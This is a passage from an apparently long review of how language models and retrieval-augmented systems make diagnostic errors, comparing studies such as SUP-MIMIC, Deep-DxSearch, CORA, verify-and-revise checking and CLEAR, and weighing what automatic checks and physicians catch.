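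The models also answered "no" too often. They recognized the disease in only 23% to 50% of the patients who had it, but correctly ruled it out in 69% to 85% of those who didn't. A wrong "no" can mean a missed diagnosis, and the four labels don't describe that error well. If the findings clearly pointed to the disease, the answer is wrong and unsupported, so it counts as hallucinated even though the model invented nothing. It also counts as a harmful override, although the model may only have failed to infer the disease from the combined findings.

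Some of the scores can't be right as published. Mistral-7B is listed as correct for 15.6% of the individual patients in convergence pairs but for both patients in 28.0% of the pairs, which is impossible if the two figures cover the same cases. The paper also says that the models did better on ordinary single cases than on divergence pairs, but its table shows the opposite for all 13. The models probably do perform poorly on pairs overall, but small differences between them mean little.

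### Four ways to misuse a record

Yu and colleagues then sorted all 128,904 wrong predictions into four failure modes, based on the explanations that the models had written.

| Failure mode | What the model does | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial neglect | Notes individual clues but doesn't combine the ones that jointly settle the diagnosis | 34.0% |
| Feature misweighting | Gives a finding too much or too little weight | 23.1% |
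| Comorbidity conflation | Confuses the disease with the patient's other conditions | 22.7% |
| Biomarker omission | Mentions a key test result but leaves it out of the decision | 20.3% |

Combinatorial neglect made up nearly half of the errors of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Its share was highest in the two medical models, which had the lowest rates of biomarker omission. Yu and colleagues conclude that recognizing important results and combining them are separate abilities. That is plausible, but because these figures are shares of each model's errors, a model that stops overlooking test results will have a larger share of combination errors even if it makes no more of them.

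The large number of predictions also makes the shares look more certain than they are. Yu and colleagues had three physicians review the quality of the benchmark, but they don't report whether physicians agreed with the failure labels. The written explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers. In most of the published examples of errors from convergence pairs, the model ultimately accepts the disease, which should be the right answer because both patients in such a pair have it.

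In one of the more convincing examples, Gemini 2.5 concluded that a 78-year-old man with sepsis, dementia and severely impaired consciousness had a sleep disorder, because critical illness and the noise and light of intensive care disrupt sleep. Yu and colleagues classify this as comorbidity conflation, since a few nights of poor sleep in a hospital don't amount to a sleep disorder. As in the earlier dissection example, a checker that scores the reasoning could label the diagnosis evidence-misled, while a doctor would label it hallucinated. Neither label shows that the model read the record correctly and drew a poor conclusion from it.

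These results are consistent with the report by Liao and colleagues that small models respond to combinations of findings, usually in a medically sensible way, because a model can respond to two findings together and still give them too little weight to change its diagnosis.

A lack of medical knowledge may not be the main cause of such failures. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested whether models could judge if a conclusion follows from clinical evidence and, separately, whether they knew the principles needed to decide. In one task, the evidence might be that 8 of 20 wounds had healed by day 14. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show that the treatment caused the healing. All but one of the models scored at least 95% on the principles, but the average score on the task itself was 49%, and the best was 77%. The task was about treatment effects rather than diagnosis,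 but it shows that a model can know a rule and still not apply it to the evidence.

### Why a diagnostic system failed in 216 cases

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of system, Deep-DxSearch, which can look up diseases, search for similar past patients and read medical literature before listing up to five possible diagnoses. Physicians reviewed 942 steps from 110 cases and judged about 99% of the reasoning steps and disease lookups to be valid or helpful. Yet they gave only 59% of the cases the top rating for correctness, which requires the right diagnosis to come first. The final answer can therefore be wrong or imprecise even when nearly every step is reasonable.

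Zheng and colleagues also had three physicians review 216 failures, in which the correct diagnosis was not among the five. Half involved common diseases and half rare ones. The physicians chose the main causes from 12 categories. The table shows the four categories the paper discusses, with counts averaged across the three physicians.

| Cause | Common diseases (108 cases) | Rare diseases (108 cases) |
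|---|---|---|
| The "correct" diagnosis is debatable | 40 | 15.3 |
| The system settled on a diagnosis too early | 24 | 31 |
| It failed to identify key features of the case | 20 | 15 |
| It failed to tell competing diagnoses apart | 12 | 18.7 |

Another of the 12 categories is dismissal of valid evidence, in which the system has good evidence and rejects it. This is closest to what people usually mean by a model ignoring its evidence, and it would often be a harmful override. Zheng and colleagues don't name it as a leading cause for either group. Settling too early is different because the system may follow the evidence it has but stop before finding the evidence that matters. The label then depends on whether the grader counts only what the system had read, as with the early answers in the test by Feng and colleagues.

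When a model fails to tell competing diagnoses apart, the error will often be labeled evidence-misled, because the same evidence can support both the wrong diagnosis and the right one.

The largest group of failures on common diseases may include many that weren't failures. Zheng and colleagues say that in the 40 debatable cases, the system's diagnosis was often clinically justifiable even though it differed from the official one. *SUP-MIMIC* seems to include a similar case. Qwen2.5-7B diagnosed a patient with a disorder of mineral metabolism, citing low calcium and high phosphate, and Yu and colleagues list this as an error. A doctor might well make the same diagnosis. If the hospital didn't code the condition, the diagnosis was evidence-based correct and counts as evidence-misled only because the answer key was incomplete.

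## Which errors do doctors and automatic checks catch, and what reduces each kind?

A doctor or a program can catch a hallucinated diagnosis by comparing it with the supplied evidence, which doesn't support it. An evidence-misled diagnosis agrees with that evidence, so catching it takes other information, such as a second source, another test or the doctor's own knowledge.

### What a check against the evidence can detect

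The table shows what happens when a perfectly accurate check compares each diagnosis with the supplied evidence.

| Outcome | Result of the check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based correct | Pass | The right diagnosis stands |
| Evidence-misled | Pass | The check misses the error |
| Knowledge-based correct | Flag | False alarm |
| Hallucinated | Flag | The check catches the error |

The false alarms are still useful, because a doctor should know when the evidence doesn't support a diagnosis. But a program that rejects or rewrites every flagged answer will lose some correct ones.

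A program can also check whether the retrieved passages address the question, as *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints* (2026) proposes. This helps show whether an error came from a poor search or from the model departing from good passages, but it doesn't reveal when a relevant passage is false.

If the table is right, wrong diagnoses can score as high for support as correct ones. Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) report a small test of this in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*. A neural network classifier predicted a disease from simulated changes in ten blood measurements. GPT-4o-mini then received the classifier's top three predictions and three retrieved disease descriptions, and wrote a list of possible diagnoses. GPT-4o scored 96 of these lists from 1 to 5.

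| | Classifier right (88 cases) | Classifier wrong (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the diagnosis | 4.15 | 3.13 |
| Grounding in the retrieved text | 3.60 | 3.63 |

The grounding score didn't indicate when the classifier was wrong. But there were only eight such cases, so the true difference in scores could be almost half a point in either direction. Also, the patients were simulated, a single language model gave all the scores, and GPT-4o-mini didn't always follow the classifier. The much larger cardiac study by Tamo and colleagues is better evidence, since its checker found support for one trained model's wrong diagnoses nearly as often as for its right ones.

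Retrieval also seems to have caused some errors in the simulated cases. The classifier was right in 88 of them, but GPT-4o-mini's list mentioned the right disease in only 69. Feto and colleagues found that the model sometimes ranked a disease that matched the retrieved text above the classifier's correct answer. The collection had only 19 descriptions for 103 diseases, so the search often could not return anything about the right disease.

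### Do doctors catch what the check misses?

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use cited evidence. They built CORA, a dermatology RAG system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, marked each passage as supporting that answer or not, and could then change their own. The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA was right.

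Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. If an answer counts as supported when at least two of them found a supporting passage, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA correct** | 143 evidence-based correct | 25 knowledge-based correct |
| **CORA wrong** | 11 evidence-misled | 13 hallucinated |

A check that flagged every unsupported answer would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. It would also have flagged 25 right answers, so about two-thirds of its flags would have been false alarms. These proportions depend on the quality of the search. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45% of the original questions for which CORA rated its search results sufficient, so unsupported answers are probably more common in ordinary use.

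With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. Always accepting CORA's answer would have raised their accuracy to 87.5%, but they would have lost all 48 of the right answers they chose when CORA was wrong.

How physicians responded to CORA depended strongly on whether they thought its citations supported its answer:

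| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians had chosen the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one, they almost always kept their answer if they rated CORA's citations irrelevant or inadequate. If they rated the citations supportive, they abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Classified by these ratings, hallucinated answers rarely misled the physicians, but evidence-misled answers often did. Both kinds should have been easiest to resist in these cases, because the physicians had just reached the right answer themselves.

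The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the deference because, as Chanda and colleagues stress, physicians rated the citations' quality and nobody varied it experimentally. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously. The key comparison also rests on only 48 decisions. No group saw answers without citations, so the study can't show whether citations helped or harmed physicians overall. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with citations that support them, contradict them or are merely on topic, and with no citations.

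They also argue that a source can only appear to support a wrong answer, for example when a passage names the right disease but lacks the fact that settles the question. That is probably true of many of these cases, but not all, because an outdated guideline can truly support a wrong answer. Closer reading can expose a passage that is merely on topic, but it won't prevent errors that come from following an outdated guideline.

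General training in AI may not be enough to protect doctors from errors in AI advice. In a randomized trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. Physicians' satisfaction with an answer isn't a good safeguard either, since *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no correlation between satisfaction and the objective quality of the citations.

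### Checking an answer and rewriting it

A *verify-and-revise* system checks a model's answer after the model writes it. A program splits the answer into single claims and retrieves passages for each one. A second model, the verifier, judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled. The first model then rewrites the contradicted claims, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no contradictions or the system reaches a limit.

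Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system in which GPT-5.4 answered from memory and GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims against the guidelines, with up to three rounds of rewriting. They used 160 questions about four European heart guidelines, tried four ways of searching the guidelines, and ran each one three times. They then reviewed all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged in the original answers, and an internist confirmed which ones contradicted the guidelines and so counted as true hallucinations.

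Many of the 606 flags concerned the same claim, and the true hallucinations amounted to 59 distinct errors. A single run found 35.6% to 41.2% of these, while three runs together found 71% to 80%, depending on the search method. Running the check several times therefore seems worthwhile, especially as each run cost less than two cents per question. The percentages are only a rough guide to how well the verifier works. They leave out errors it never flagged, which makes it look better than it was. But each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some errors a run "missed" may not have been in its answer.

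Fewer than half of the flags were right:

| What the review found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 |
| Verifier's mistake: the claim agreed with the guidelines | 235 |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 |
| Claim from a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Even an accurate check would produce false alarms like the 50 claims that were correct according to another source. The 235 mistakes are an additional problem because the system rewrites whatever the verifier flags. They involved 75 distinct claims, and rewriting changed 15 of those from right to wrong.

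Of the 1,920 final answers, 32 (1.7%) still contained a genuine error that the verifier flagged. These 32 answers contained 49 such errors, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%). Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced hallucinated content about tenfold.

That conclusion covers only the errors that the verifier flagged. The internist also reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with an uncertainty range of 95 to 963. The verifier may therefore have missed more errors than the 284 true hallucinations it flagged.

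Most of the confirmed errors were small shifts in a number or in the strength of a recommendation. For example, one accepted error gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A simple program that compares numbers might catch many of these. Rechecking claims with another model could also help doctors decide which ones to review. When GPT-5.4 rechecked a sample of the accepted claims, 3 of the 11 that it flagged were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 that it didn't flag.

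Language models are much worse at checking citations if they can't look them up. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, built a system that answers questions about six nerve and muscle diseases from a database of facts, each linked to a published article. Three language models rated how verifiable its answers were from 1 to 5. They gave the system 4.59 and gave 4.34 to GPT-4.1, which answered from memory and cited no relevant articles. After the judges received a report on which cited articles existed and were relevant, the system's score was 4.65 and GPT-4.1's fell to 1.38.

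A real and relevant article may still not support the claim it is cited for. Ahmed and colleagues report 99% agreement between 200 claims and the abstracts cited for them, but this figure counts every claim that the abstracts did not contradict. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims, contradicted 1%, and were on topic but did not state the claim in the rest.

In another test, Ahmed and colleagues planted 15 false statements in the system's evidence. The model resisted 12, repeated 2 and partly adopted 1. One of the two it repeated was that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are a standard treatment. They argue that doctors could detect all 15 by tracing them to their sources, but they didn't test whether doctors would. Tracing works if the cited article doesn't contain the false statement. If the article itself is wrong, the doctor will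 find a passage that supports the error, and CORA's users often gave in when that happened.

### Comparing sources with each other

A system needs a second source to check the evidence against if it is to catch an evidence-misled answer. *MedRAGChecker* compares each claim with a database of medical facts as well as with the retrieved passages. Adding the database raised its agreement with human judgments from 63.4% to 69.8% on claims that could change a medical decision.

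*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) has a model answer each question three times: from memory, with passages from a fixed local collection, and with results from a web search. The model then compares the three answers, their evidence and the quality of the web sources. It can keep an answer, switch to another or search again.

The hardest case is when the web answer contradicts an answer that memory and the local collection agree on. The web may have newer evidence, or it may simply be wrong. CLEAR has a safeguard for each possibility:

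- The *override guard* applies when the model is inclined to accept the web answer. It rejects the change unless the web results include at least one high-quality source and a further search confirms the new answer.
- The *challenge audit* applies when the model is inclined to keep the shared answer. It reopens the question if there is at least one high-quality source or two medium-quality ones against that answer, and changes it only if a further search clearly supports the web answer.

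The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, answered correctly with each kind of evidence.

| Question set | Memory alone | Local passages | Web results | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 92.4 | 92.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 79.4 | 82.0 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| NEJM-QA (specialist exams) | 84.1 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 85.0 |

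Web results alone lowered accuracy on all three sets. Local passages helped only on PubMedQA, where the search found the abstract the question was based on 55% of the time. CLEAR avoided most of the harm, but it produced only about 21 more correct answers out of 2,428 than memory alone.

The gains were larger for Qwen-3.5-9B, a weaker model. CLEAR raised its accuracy from 72.2% to 80.0% on MedQA and from 66.6% to 73.7% on NEJM-QA. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o, which ran the web searches. With GPT-4o searching, CLEAR answered 14 more of the 126 internal-medicine questions in NEJM-QA correctly than Qwen did alone. With a different search service, it answered only 5 more correctly.

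Results on free-text questions were mixed. On MedRBench, a set of patient cases drawn from published reports, CLEAR raised o3-mini's score from 71.3 to 82.4 and Qwen's from 61.1 to 74.7. Its searches found the original case report for 60% to 78% of cases, though, depending on the model and task. Wang and colleagues regard this as successful retrieval, since the reports didn't contain the test questions. But a new patient has no published report to find, so these gains probably overstate how much CLEAR would help in a clinic. On HealthBench, which grades replies in realistic health conversations, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242 and raised Qwen's from 0.318 to 0.344. Wang and colleagues think the added evidence interfered with answers that o3-mini already got right.

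CLEAR's safeguards also rely on agreement between the model's answer from memory and its answer from local passages. Because the same model produces both, they can repeat the same error, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. If a new trial shows that the shared answer is wrong, the override guard may delay or block the correction.

### Which remedy for which error?

Reducing one kind of error can increase another. In the table, the labels for CLEAR's two safeguards are based on how the final answer compares with the web results.

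| Remedy | Outcome it should reduce | What it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Verify-and-revise | Hallucinated | Evidence-misled, if the reference passages are wrong |
| Declining to answer without sufficient evidence (the sufficiency gate) | Hallucinated | Unanswered questions, including ones the model would have gotten right |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards support | Hallucinated | Evidence-misled |
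| Checking that evidence concerns the right drug or patient | Evidence-misled, when the grader missed the mix-up | Unanswered questions |
| Comparing the evidence with an independent source | Evidence-misled | False alarms, if the second source is incomplete or outdated |
| CLEAR's override guard | Evidence-misled | Hallucinated, if it rejects sound new evidence |
| CLEAR's challenge audit | Hallucinated, when the shared answer is outdated | Evidence-misled, if the web results are wrong |

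Some of these effects are better established than others. The entry for reinforcement learning is based on Tamo and colleagues' counts, although evidence-misled diagnoses rose in only some of their models. Wang and colleagues didn't grade support, so the entries for CLEAR are based on its design, not on outcome counts. Masimov and colleagues checked answers only against current guidelines they had verified by hand, so their study doesn't show how verify-and-revise handles bad reference passages.

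The best choice therefore depends on where a hospital's errors come from. If its guidelines are current and its model often departs from them, verify-and-revise addresses the main problem, provided someone measures how often the verifier is wrong. If the model closely follows the passages it is given but the search returns poor ones, stricter checking against those passages will do little, and a better search or a second source should help more. If a false test result in the patient's record misleads the model, no guideline can correct it, and the doctor may need to repeat the test.

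Automatic checks can also miss problems that a doctor would consider serious. Chen and colleagues, whose training method rewards supported claims, acknowledge that an NLI model may not detect misleading emphasis or a missing caveat. An answer could recommend a drug, leave out the warning in the same source passage, and still pass a check of every claim it makes.

How a system presents its evidence may also matter. Chanda and colleagues suggest warning doctors when the search was weak, showing whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. They haven't tested these designs. They also recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the doctor and the system disagree and the system is wrong. Otherwise, CORA's overall gain of nearly 12 percentage points would hide the cases in which doctors gave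 up right answers. Researchers can count these cases only if doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the system's.
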